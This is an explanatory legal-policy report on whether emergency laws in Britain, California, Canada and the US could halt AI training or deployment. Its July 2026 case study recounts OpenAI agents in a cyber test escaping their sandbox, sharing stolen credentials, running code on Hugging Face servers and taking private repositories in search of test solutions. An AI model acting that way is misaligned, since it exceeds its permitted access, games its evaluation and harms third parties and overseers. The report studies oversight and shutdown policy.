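# Can general emergency laws be used to halt AI training or deployment?

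## Which laws are in question, and who says they would fail in an AI crisis?

All-hazards emergency statutes give a government special powers in any serious emergency, whatever its cause. Legislatures wrote most of them with floods, strikes, epidemics and war in mind, and kept the wording broad because nobody can foresee every emergency. These laws let a minister or governor evacuate a town, requisition trucks or close a building without waiting for new legislation. Lawyers and policy researchers now ask whether the same laws would let officials stop a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system.

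The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of companies build. A halt order is a legally binding instruction to stop training such a model, to stop providing it to users, or to shut the facility that runs it. A halt is precautionary if officials order it because a system looks dangerous, before it has harmed anybody. Precautionary halts are usually harder to justify because officials can't point to harm that has already occurred.

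### How an emergency statute works

Most emergency statutes have four main parts. The trigger is the legal test that officials must meet before they can use the statute's powers, for instance that an event threatens serious harm to people. The grant of powers sets out what they may then do. The limits on those powers nearly always include a time limit. Emergency regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, for example, lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Penalties give people a reason to obey. Anyone who willfully defies a priority or allocation order under the US Defense Production Act risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that spends billions on chips, though the prison term may matter more to its executives.

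Three kinds of law matter most for AI. Civil-contingency laws, mainly the British Act of 2004, let ministers make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. State emergency-services laws in the United States let a governor proclaim an emergency and then suspend rules, direct state agencies and take over private property. California's law matters more than most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Defense-production laws let a government influence what private industry makes and for whom. The American one, passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president put government contracts ahead of a company's other work and use allocation orders to direct the use of materials, services or facilities. Its trigger is national defense rather than emergency as such, so it fits the all-hazards label only loosely.

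Australia's critical infrastructure law is closer to a purpose-built tool. It lets the government give an operator an "action direction", an order to do or stop doing something during an incident.

### What a halt order would have to stop

Training is the computation that produces or changes a model. It runs on compute, meaning chips and the data centers that house them, often for weeks or months, and produces a set of numbers called weights. Halting training ends that job, but the weights saved up to that point stay on disk. Anyone who has them and enough chips can resume training, so an order that stops training without dealing with the saved copies only delays it.

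Deployment is running a trained model, whether for the public or inside the company that made it. Halting it means stopping every running copy, and the copies may be in many buildings in several countries. An order to withdraw a model from the public would also miss the case that worries some researchers most. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional developer that never releases its dangerous system, but sets it to work on its own research and loses control of it. The paper also points out that nobody can "unrelease" a model's weights once they have leaked or been published, so a halt order to the developer would not stop anyone else from running the model.

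AI developers, cloud providers and data center operators can each physically carry out a halt, and one firm often fills two or all three roles. The developer has the most precise control, because its engineers can end one training job, switch off one model, revoke access and secure the weights while everything else keeps running. A cloud provider, which rents out compute, can suspend the developer's account or take back the machines, but it may not know which job on those machines is the dangerous one. The data center operator controls the building, electricity, cooling and network links. It can shut down a hall without understanding the software inside, but this also cuts off every other tenant in the hall. Officials who cannot get the developer to cooperate therefore have to use less precise measures that affect more uninvolved parties.

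### The four charges, and the reply

Critics say that the general emergency laws would fail in an AI crisis because they are uncertain, slow, narrow and litigable.

The laws are uncertain because nobody knows beforehand whether their old wording covers an AI system. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, told TIME in 2025 that ministers might pull their levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". He also considers the laws slow, because the government may need action "perhaps within hours" and not get it. The laws are narrow if they reach the wrong companies or acts, a problem Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, covers in its submissions on data centers and AI firms. They are litigable if a company can persuade a court to suspend an order while judges decide whether it was lawful. That risk bears on the American powers covered in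 the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum on the Defense Production Act and in a Brown University paper on electricity and networks.

Shaffer Shane was arguing for new legislation, and in his remarks to TIME he was predicting how a crisis would go, not interpreting any section of any Act. He has some support from people with other concerns. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, writes that the emergency powers in Part II of the Civil Contingencies Act are "widely regarded as inadequate" for war with an equal adversary, and that the government left the Act unused during Covid for reasons still in dispute. But running a country through a long war is a much larger job than switching off a model, so a law that is inadequate for war could still be adequate for halting AI.

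Technical research offers better support for the charge of uncertainty. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response. They define loss of control as the failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Even if a statute's trigger is broad enough to cover that, an official still has to decide when to invoke it, with no agreed sign to look for.

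The opposing view is that legislators made these powers broad on purpose, that judges are reluctant to overrule a government during an emergency, and that a legislature can fill any remaining gap within days. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. This shows that lawmakers can act quickly, but also that the government preferred to write a new law even though it already had an emergency statute. A week is a long time if Shaffer Shane is right that governments would have only hours to respond.

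British ministers have made a different, practical objection. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centers or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Members of the House of Lords later put forward similar powers, which the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere, as Mondaq (2026) reports. This objection does not contradict the critics' claims about defects in the present law.

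The details of Sobel's amendment help to show which problems are specific to old laws and which would arise under any law. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, ministers would have to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Even a power designed for AI would therefore be open to legal challenge, as its supporters intend. The amendment would also require operators to install the technical means of shutting down and rehearse using them. Ministers could not put that equipment in place by making an emergency regulation on the day of a crisis, so on this point the case for legislating early looks strong whatever the courts would do.

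The government has since shifted its position somewhat. On 19 October 2026 it tabled its own amendment to the same bill, meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Inspections would not halt training or deployment, but they could produce the evidence officials would need before ordering a halt. The events of July 2026 suggest that officials lacked this evidence more than they lacked the power to act.

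### The test case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that plan and act through software tools, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during a test of how well two OpenAI models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, with some safeguards off so that the results would show their full ability.

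According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents began on July 8 to exploit a flaw in an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and used it to reach the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed and shared them on an improvised message board. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories in search of those solutions. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's postmortem told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

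Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. On July 16 it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system. The company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model had powered the agents or whose they were.

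OpenAI did not know either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems, and on July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company. The two firms shared information and found that the credentials matched. OpenAI stopped the tests that day and reduced the research environment's internet access. It told the public on July 21, five days after the first disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

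Hugging Face removed the agents from its own systems, and OpenAI, not a government, acted to contain them at the source. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down the workloads using that family of prototypes and locked down the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and running of the prototype and of models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which staff had since identified. Nine days passed between the first containment measures and the last shutdown, even though OpenAI had full control of its own machines and every reason to hurry. An official giving the same instruction from outside would be unlikely to get it carried out faster.

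Even a government with perfect legal powers would have had nobody to send a halt order to between July 11, when the break-in started, and July 20, because the victim could not name the attacker and the developer had not recognized its own agents. From July 20 the developer was already stopping. An order could have changed the outcome only before the break-in, and there were opportunities then. On June 27 a monitoring tool picked up agents probing OpenAI's research network, but staff traced the activity to the cyber test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after agents had overloaded the package server, responders found that the agents had also taken administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took the server offline. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, the day before the agents got out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes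 these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

A halt on July 6 would have been precautionary in the strict sense, and it would probably have worked. The facts that could have justified it were in OpenAI's own systems, and even the leaders of its incident response had not recognized the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

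The July 2026 case is a limited test because the known harm fell mainly on one company. OpenAI also cooperated, investigated itself and published the results, so the case doesn't show what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate. It is much more useful for examining whether an event of this size meets a legal trigger, whether the law reaches the companies involved, and how quickly officials could have learned enough to act.

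Wasil and colleagues had seen part of this problem two years earlier, when they examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI emergencies. They separated three steps: officials have to receive the information, pass it to someone senior who understands it, and intervene in time. They found a gap at the first step that closely matches the June alert. The executive order on AI then in force, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report the results of formal safety tests, but a developer that noticed something alarming outside such a test had no duty to tell anyone. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) later addressed the response, proposing that a government agency coordinate emergency containment.

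Wasil and colleagues say that in their loss-of-control scenario, the federal government should halt further development of the system, secure its weights and bring AI and national security experts together within 48 hours of the warning signs. They do not name a statute that would permit the halt. In their conclusion, they list the ability "to quickly shut down a datacenter" as a topic for future work, along with knowing where the major data centers are. They add that it may be essential for the government to have such authority before an emergency starts, but they do not say whether it already does.

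## Would a dangerous AI system count as an emergency?

Governments can use emergency laws to halt an AI system only if the situation meets the legal test for an emergency. The British, American and Canadian tests differ a good deal. Some depend on an event's effects on people, others on its cause or the country it came from.

Three cases show the differences. In the hospital case, AI agents are disrupting hospitals and payment systems. In the single-company case, agents have broken into one firm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In the training-run case, tests show that a model still in training can do dangerous things, such as break into well-defended networks without human help, but it has not hurt anyone, so a halt would be precautionary.

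### Britain: a closed list of harms

Part 2 of the UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* contains the Act's emergency powers, and section 19 defines "emergency" for that Part. An emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom or in one of its nations or regions. War or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security also counts.

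The list of harms to human welfare is closed. An event threatens human welfare only if it involves, causes or may cause at least one of these:

- deaths
- injuries or sickness
- people losing their homes
- damaged property
- an interrupted supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- a breakdown in communications
- a breakdown in transport
- a breakdown in health services

The list does not mention AI, but it doesn't need to, because every item is an effect rather than a cause. If payments stop, that is a disruption of a supply of money whether the cause is a criminal gang, a bad software update or a large group of AI agents. Section 22 includes restoring the activities of banks among the purposes of emergency regulations, so Parliament clearly had the financial system in mind, though a lawyer might object that electronic payments are not a "supply of money".

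The list does not count losing control of a model, or the theft of software or secrets, as a harm in itself. Harm to national security counts only if it comes from war or terrorism. If AI agents stole defense secrets with no hostile state or terrorist behind them, the theft would fall outside the definition unless it might also cause deaths or another harm on the list.

Ministers can fix such gaps only to a limited extent. The Secretary of State can make an order adding the disruption of another supply, system, facility or service to the list, but both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. Under Part 1 of the Act, which covers local planning, ministers can also declare by order that a particular event counts as an emergency, again with Parliament's approval. Part 2 has no equivalent power, so a minister who is unsure whether an AI system meets the test cannot settle the question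 by declaring that it does.

The event can happen anywhere, as long as it threatens damage in the United Kingdom. A training run in Texas could therefore count as an emergency under British law, although a British order might have no effect there.

Section 21 requires that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is "about to occur". It also requires an urgent need for regulations to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a public consultation on the Act, calls the conditions for using Part 2 the "triple lock" and includes among them a requirement from elsewhere in the Act that the regulations be appropriate and proportionate.

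The person making the regulations has to be "satisfied" that these conditions hold. Nobody else has to agree beforehand, though the regulations must open with a statement specifying the nature of the emergency. This leaves a minister some room for judgment when the evidence is incomplete.

One part of section 21 weakens the objection about uncertainty. Ministers may treat emergency regulations as necessary if they cannot find out, without risking serious delay, whether another law would be enough. The UK Parliament expected that officials in a crisis might not know which of their existing powers worked, and it made that a reason for using this Act. Doubts about the reach of other British laws therefore strengthen the case for emergency regulations, as long as there is an emergency.

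### California: an open list, written for fires and floods

California's test is less strict about causes. Under the state's Government Code, which FindLaw reproduces, a state of emergency requires an official proclamation and either a disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property" in California. The code's examples of causes include fire, flood, epidemic, riot, drought and cyberterrorism.

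California legislators added cyberterrorism to the state's definition of an emergency in 2018 (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 532*, 2018) and electromagnetic pulse attacks in 2022 (LegiScan, *CA SB468*, 2022). The current wording still includes cyberterrorism (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026). Other states, including Utah and Virginia, have made similar changes, according to Greenberg's *Examples of States that Expressly Include and Define Cyber Incidents* (2022).

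It is debatable whether AI agents acting on their own, with no political aim, can commit cyberterrorism, but the answer probably doesn't matter because the list of emergencies is open. Its examples follow the words "such as" and end with "or other conditions". Courts sometimes read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things that resemble the examples. But these examples include riots, plant disease and volcanic predictions, and about the only thing the listed conditions share is that they can overwhelm local government.

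That shared feature is also a separate part of the test. The conditions must be, or be likely to be, beyond the control of any single county or city, and must require the combined forces of a "mutual aid region", an area whose local governments help one another in a crisis. The hospital case would easily meet this requirement, because several counties would be diverting ambulances at once. The training-run case fits it badly, because a few engineers at one company can stop a training run, and help from local governments wouldn't make that easier. The company's lawyers could argue that a training run its own staff can switch off doesn't require the combined forces of a mutual aid region.

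A governor could answer that the test concerns what happens if the staff do not switch the AI system off. The code partly supports this answer, because the scale test covers conditions that are "likely to be" beyond local control.

### Canada: the cause matters

Canada's Emergencies Act is harder to apply to AI. A national emergency must be urgent, critical and temporary. It must seriously endanger the lives, health or safety of Canadians on a scale that a province cannot handle, or seriously threaten the country's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. The Act also requires that no other law of Canada can deal with the situation effectively.

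The federal government must then place the event in one of four categories, defined largely by cause. A public welfare emergency must come from a natural phenomenon, a disease, an accident or pollution. A public order emergency must come from a threat to the security of Canada, a term that covers sabotage, espionage and serious political violence. The other two are international emergencies and war.

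In the hospital case, officials would naturally call the emergency an "accident" if a developer had lost control of its agents, and "sabotage" if someone had sent them. During the first hours, they might not know which had happened, and therefore which kind of emergency to declare. British ministers would avoid this problem because they can describe the emergency by its effects.

### The American federal tests: where it came from, and what it is for

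The US federal government has no single all-hazards emergency test like Britain's. Two of the powers that critics and supporters discuss most apply under very different conditions.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict transactions that involve foreign countries or nationals. It applies only when there is an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, adds that the emergency must relate to US national security, foreign policy or the US economy. It cites a count in which IEEPA was the sole or primary statute in 65 of 71 national emergencies declared since 1976, so presidents have not found the test hard to meet.

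For AI, however, the foreign-source requirement produces odd results. If an American company's AI agents, running in American data centers, shut down American hospitals, the disaster could fail the test however serious it was, while a much smaller attack directed by a group abroad could pass. A president could look for a foreign link in the domestic case, such as a foreign thief who had stolen the model's weights, and the word "substantially" leaves some room to argue that the link is enough. Without such a link, the requirement isn't met, which limits the law's use against leading American models.

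IEEPA is much more permissive about timing. In April 2015, President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad. More than eight years later, the 2023 executive order on AI relied on the same declaration to require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers. According to Bullock and colleagues, the proposed rule that followed would also have required providers to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a model capable of malicious cyber activity. The government did not have to show that any such model existed or that an attack was near. Under American economic law, an emergency can continue for years if the president renews it annually.

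The Defense Production Act does not require an emergency. Officials can use its main powers over industry to promote "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly expanded. It now includes homeland security, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. When the 2023 order used the Act to collect information from AI developers, opponents objected that AI was not a "national emergency". Bullock and colleagues call this objection legally dubious. They seem right about when the Act can be used, because the definition of "national defense" does not require harm to be imminent. But they were judging a duty to report, and an order to stop work would raise harder questions about what the Act's powers cover.

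### The three cases side by side

The table shows how each trigger applies to the three cases. It covers only whether officials could meet the test, not whether the law would then let them order a halt.

| Trigger | Agents disrupting hospitals and payments now | Agents have broken into one company | Dangerous capabilities in tests, no harm yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Met: disruption of health services and of a supply of money | Not met on the known facts: no "serious damage" threatened in the UK | Arguable: depends on "threatens" and "about to occur" |
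| California Emergency Services Act | Met if the effects are in California: "extreme peril" beyond any one county's control | Not met: neither extreme peril nor a need for regional forces | Arguable: peril can come before harm, but the scale test fits badly |
| Canada's Emergencies Act | Probably met, as an "accident" or as sabotage | Not met: no danger beyond a province's capacity | Unlikely: an accident must be real or imminent, and the danger national in scale |
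| US economic emergency powers (IEEPA) | Met only if the threat comes substantially from abroad | Not met: American agents, American victim | Not met for an American developer without a foreign link |
| US Defense Production Act | Met: protection and restoration of critical infrastructure | Weak: depends on treating the victim as critical infrastructure | Arguable: no imminence needed, but officials must show a link to "national defense" |

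The charge of uncertainty is weak in the hospital case. British and Californian officials could easily find statutory wording that covers the event, and they wouldn't need to understand why the agents behaved as they did. The main exception is IEEPA, because its wording fairly clearly excludes purely domestic threats.

The single-company case is fairly clearly not an emergency. Hugging Face contained the break-in and repaired the damage itself. The British test requires "serious damage", and although Parliament did not define "serious", the surrounding words suggest damage beyond a single firm. Under Part 1 of the Act, an emergency can threaten damage in "a place" in the United Kingdom. Under Part 2, which contains the strong powers, the damage must be in the United Kingdom or in "a Part or region" of it. Parliament apparently wanted to require a larger event before ministers could make emergency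 law.

For a few days in July 2026, before OpenAI recognized the agents as its own, a minister could still have argued that the break-in was an emergency. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 agents were communicating with one another and that 700 of them carried out the attack. Those figures came out only later, but an official who had them at the time could reasonably have said that hundreds of coordinated agents of unknown origin threatened far more than one company. Because "threatens" refers to what may happen next, a break-in can be an emergency while its source is unknown and stop being one once the source is found.

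Anyone who wants governments to step in when an incident is as serious as the Hugging Face one therefore needs some basis other than an emergency statute. This doesn't show that the law failed, since it would be a bad statute if it let ministers rule by regulation every time hackers entered a company.

### "About to occur" and the precautionary halt

The critics' best argument concerns training runs. In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones said that the British government lacked "clear statutory power" to direct an emergency shutdown, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). In the reply LBC quotes, the government did not claim that an existing Act supplied this power. The word "clear" is important because the power to order a halt before any harm may exist, but a minister could not be sure of it.

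Suppose a developer tells ministers that its half-trained model can take over other companies' networks, and that the company plans to keep training it. To use emergency powers, the ministers must be satisfied that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. The developer's lawyers would argue that a capability is not an event, because stored weights do nothing until someone runs them. On this view, no harm is about to occur until someone decides to use the model outside the laboratory.

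Part 1 of the Act requires councils, police forces and other local bodies to plan for an emergency that is "likely to occur". Part 2 uses the phrase "about to occur" instead. Judges usually assume that different words in the same Act mean different things, which gives some support to the argument that a probable disaster at some unknown date would not be enough under Part 2.

An AI risk can be grave without being imminent. LBC quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as estimating a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. If he is right, this is a graver danger than any flood or strike that British ministers have planned for, but a risk with a ten-year horizon is not "about to occur" in any ordinary sense. His estimate is also not about a particular model that somebody could halt.

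The best reply comes from reading sections 19 and 21 together. An emergency is a situation that *threatens* serious damage, not the damage itself. Section 21 therefore requires a threatening situation to have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur, but the damage can be further off. If a model in training already threatens serious damage, the emergency is happening now, and the government does not need to rely on the words "about to occur". The rest of the Act fits this reading. The list of harms includes those that an event "may cause", and ministers can make regulations to prevent an effect of the emergency as well as to control it, which they could hardly do if they had to wait for the effect to occur.

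This is a good reading of the text, but it could cover too much. Every chemical plant and nuclear power station may cause loss of life. If that were enough, Britain would be in a permanent state of emergency, so a court would have to separate a threat from an ordinary hazard. The words "may cause" describe the kinds of harm that count, but the situation must still threaten serious damage. The dispute then moves from the meaning of "about to occur" to the meaning of "threatens", and ministers would need evidence that this particular model was on course to do harm unless somebody intervened. It would help a lot if the model had tried to get out of its test environment, if its release were a few days away, or if there were signs that someone had stolen the weights. A high score on a test of hacking skill alone would probably not be enough.

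The July 2026 incident supports both sides. The agents escaped during a test, which is strong evidence against the claim that a model is harmless until its developer releases it. The incident also shows how hard it would be for a minister to be "satisfied" in time. A minister who ordered a halt before the escape would have had to disagree with OpenAI's own staff, based on evidence those staff had already seen and discounted.

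California's list of emergency causes includes the governor's warning of an earthquake or volcanic prediction, so a forecast can create a state of emergency there before a disaster happens. Treating a training run the same way would be difficult more because of the quality of the forecast than the wording of the law. Geologists have instruments and long records, while AI researchers dispute what their tests mean and, as Somani and colleagues found, have no clear threshold for raising the alarm. A governor could sign the proclamation, but opponents would then challenge the evidence.

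The last chance to prevent a harm may also come long before the harm. Once a training run has finished and copies of the weights have spread, a halt order may be useless even if nobody uses the model for months. The British Act partly addresses this problem by defining "serious delay" to include a delay that might seriously obstruct the prevention of serious damage. That definition helps to decide whether a minister may act without waiting for a formal order from the monarch, and whether other laws would be too slow, but not whether there is an emergency. The risk of losing the last chance to act can make action urgent, but ministers would still have to show that the situation threatens serious damage.

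The requirement of proportionality may help ministers justify a halt. Pausing one training run costs a company money and delays its work, but the developer keeps the saved weights and can resume if the alarm proves false. A judge who was unsure about the evidence might accept such an order more readily than a curfew. That would give ministers a reason to keep a precautionary halt short and specific, though doing so can't make a weak threat count as an emergency.

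A law written for AI would not necessarily do better. According to the text in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the shutdown power that Alex Sobel proposed required an AI system already in use to have contributed to a compromise of a network, so it would not have covered a training run. The Act of 2004 is wider on this point, even though the amendment was meant to fill gaps in the Act.

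British courts have not ruled on any of this because no government has ever used Part 2. The Cabinet Office confirms this in its consultation, which ran from July 14 to October 4, 2026 and asked whether the definition of an emergency and the triple lock are still right. The Cabinet Office also describes emergency regulations as a last resort and warns planners not to assume that the powers will be available. Officials who have worked under that advice for two decades will probably read "about to occur" cautiously, even if a court would allow a broader reading.

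## Could Britain's Civil Contingencies Act be used to switch off an AI system?

The Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers order almost any measure that would switch off an AI system running in Britain, if they are satisfied that there is an emergency. The Act sets few limits on what emergency regulations can cover, but tighter ones on how long they last, how severely courts can punish people who disobey them, and how far ministers can go in response to a given danger.

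### Who makes the regulations, and when Parliament votes

The monarch ordinarily makes emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order issued on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make the regulations alone. The prime minister, any Secretary of State and the Commissioners of the Treasury qualify as senior ministers, so a home secretary could then sign regulations closing a data center.

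Parliament votes after the regulations are made. The minister must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. Even if approved, they last at most 30 days. Regulations made on June 1 and laid on June 2 would need both votes by the end of June 8, and would expire at the end of June 30. If a House is on a break with more than five days left, it must return within five days. The two Houses together can also amend the regulations or end them early.

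A minister can make new regulations when the old ones expire, so a halt could continue for months if both Houses kept approving it. Ending the regulations also doesn't undo what officials did under them. If officials deleted a model's weights on the third day and Parliament rejected the regulations on the sixth, the vote would not make the deletion unlawful.

The 30-day limit is a bigger problem for halting training than for halting deployment. OpenAI needed nine days to finish containing its agents in July 2026, well within the life of one set of regulations. But a training run that was too dangerous to continue on day 1 would probably still be too dangerous on day 31. Ministers would then need Parliament to vote every month or pass a new Act.

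### What a minister could order

Section 22 allows emergency regulations to do anything that an Act of Parliament could do, or that the Crown could do under its historic powers. Several of the examples it lists fit AI closely.

Regulations under the Act can ban "specified activities", which could include training or running a particular model. They can also let an official give written or spoken orders, so a phone call to the duty engineer could be a valid order to halt a system. Finally, they can give someone a duty and require that person to carry it out, which ministers could use to make a developer's own staff shut the model down.

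If the company refuses, regulations can let officials requisition or confiscate property, such as the building or the servers, with or without compensation. Regulations can also permit the destruction of property. Lawyers might dispute whether a file of model weights is property, but ministers could avoid that dispute by ordering the company to delete it, since an Act of Parliament could plainly require that. As a last step, regulations can let the Defence Council, which runs the armed forces, authorize their deployment.

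Section 22 also lets ministers suspend or change other laws. A cloud provider might be reluctant to cut off a customer if doing so would breach another legal duty, and emergency regulations could remove that duty while they were in force.

Ministers don't have to try every other law before making emergency regulations. The regulations can count as necessary if it is unclear whether another law applies, or if that law "might be insufficiently effective". This condition is easy to meet for AI, because Britain has no statute written for shutting down a model.

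### The limits

Section 23 requires every provision to be appropriate for dealing with the emergency and its effect to be in proportion to the danger. This is the limit most likely to matter. A minister who shuts down a whole data center to stop one customer's model must be able to explain why a narrower order would not have worked.

The penalties are light. Regulations can make it an offense to disobey them, to disobey an order given under them, or to obstruct an official. Only the lower criminal courts can try these offenses, and the maximum sentence is three months in prison plus a fine at level 5 of the standard scale. Level 5 fines have been unlimited in England and Wales since 2015 but are still capped at £5,000 in Scotland. The US Defense Production Act, by comparison, allows up to a year in prison. An executive who believed that a halt would cost the company billions might disobey.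 Ministers would therefore do well to include a power to enter the building and switch the machines off, which works whether or not the company cooperates.

Emergency regulations can't amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, change criminal procedure, force anyone into military service, or ban strikes. The ban on amending those laws means a company can still go to court, and the other limits hardly affect an AI shutdown.

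Emergency regulations must also require a senior minister to appoint a Regional Nominated Coordinator for each English region they cover, or an Emergency Coordinator for Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, a formality that a hurried drafter could miss. Parliament designed the English role around regional government offices that closed in 2010. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022) recommended abolishing the role, and 74% of respondents to a public consultation agreed. The role is still in the Act, so regulations to close one building in Slough would have to provide for a coordinator for the whole of South East England.

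If the data center were in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, ministers would also have to consult the devolved government. They could skip this if the matter were urgent, and the regulations would be valid even if ministers wrongly failed to consult.

### Regulations for closing one data center

Take the hospital case, and assume that officials have traced the agents to one data center in England. The regulations might run as follows:

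1. AI agents running at a named data center are disrupting hospitals and payment systems in England. (The regulations must open with a statement of the emergency.)
2. The regulations apply in the named region, and a senior minister must appoint a coordinator for it.
3. Nobody may train or run the named model at the site, or any copy of it or model derived from it.
4. A named official may order the data center operator, the cloud provider or the developer to stop particular jobs, disconnect machines from the internet, preserve logs and weights, and hand over information.
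5. If they don't comply, officials may enter the site, take control of the equipment and cut its power.
6. Officials must keep other customers' systems running where they can safely separate them from the model.
7. Disobeying these rules or obstructing an official is an offense.
8. The regulations expire in 14 days.

A competent government lawyer could probably draft this in an afternoon, and could draft most of it before any emergency. The third item needs to cover copies and derived models. OpenAI's last shutdown in July concerned a saved version that its staff had overlooked, and an order that named only one model would not have covered it. The sixth item is meant to help show that the regulations are proportionate.

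The opening statement must also declare that the minister is satisfied that there is an emergency, that the regulations are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent. It must declare that the minister is satisfied that the regulations contain only appropriate provisions, have a proportionate effect, and are compatible with the rights in the Human Rights Act, which include a company's right to its property. A minister making the regulations alone must also declare that they are satisfied there is no time for an Order in Council.

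In the hospital case, proportionality is likely to be the hardest of these to satisfy, because the minister has to justify closing the hall and not just ending the job. The minister might argue that the operator can't tell which job is responsible, or that the agents have spread to other machines in the building. For a model still in training, it would be much harder to establish that there is an emergency at all.

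The first item also needs an address, and no minister could have supplied one in July 2026, while the source of the agents was unknown. Emergency regulations could demand information from every large data center in the country. That might be a sensible first set of regulations in such a case, but ministers would have to defend a very broad demand with very little evidence. Whether the regulations could apply to a company abroad is a separate question.

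### Why no government has used Part 2

The Cabinet Office gave two main reasons in its 2022 review. The conditions are "deliberately stringent", so that Parliament handles emergency legislation in the normal way wherever possible. The government also prefers laws written for a particular kind of emergency, such as a disruption to energy or water supplies. Parliament has already considered whether the powers in those laws are proportionate, and the people who use or obey them know them in advance.

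The important precedent is Covid-19, which clearly fit the Act's definition of an emergency. According to the review, the government considered using Part 2 but ultimately did not need it. Instead, it made most of the English lockdown rules under the older Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act to provide much of the rest.

People who think the Act would fail in an AI crisis can fairly argue that if ministers would not use Part 2 for a disease that was visibly killing people, they may not use it for a model whose danger depends on disputed test results. There are also no old regulations to copy, no court rulings and no officials who have used it before. Mason quotes a warning about such inexperience from Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant in 1939. The government's plan for entering the Second World War rested on the theory that "it could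 be operated by people who had no previous dealings with it", which Wells thought events had proved wrong.

But the pandemic doesn't show that the powers themselves were inadequate. The government didn't use Part 2 because ministers could rely on the 1984 Act and had time to pass a new law. Both reasons would be much weaker in an AI emergency that required action within hours, because there is no AI equivalent of the 1984 Act and Parliament could not pass one in time. Under the Civil Contingencies Act's own terms, an AI crisis with no specific law available is a better case for emergency regulations than Covid was.

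The official inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government consider using Part 2 as an interim framework early in a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass a more specific law with proper safeguards. If the government took this approach to AI, ministers would stop the system under emergency regulations on the first day, and Parliament would have up to 30 days to decide what should happen next. This would answer much of the objection that regulations expire too soon, but ministers would still have to be willing to use a power that their predecessors had always avoided.

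### What the official reviews have asked

The 2022 review concluded that Part 2 was still fit for purpose as a last resort and that the government should not change the conditions for using it. Of the people who answered the question about those conditions, 77% opposed changing them. This is weak evidence about AI because the government collected the answers between July and September 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and asked about national resilience in general.

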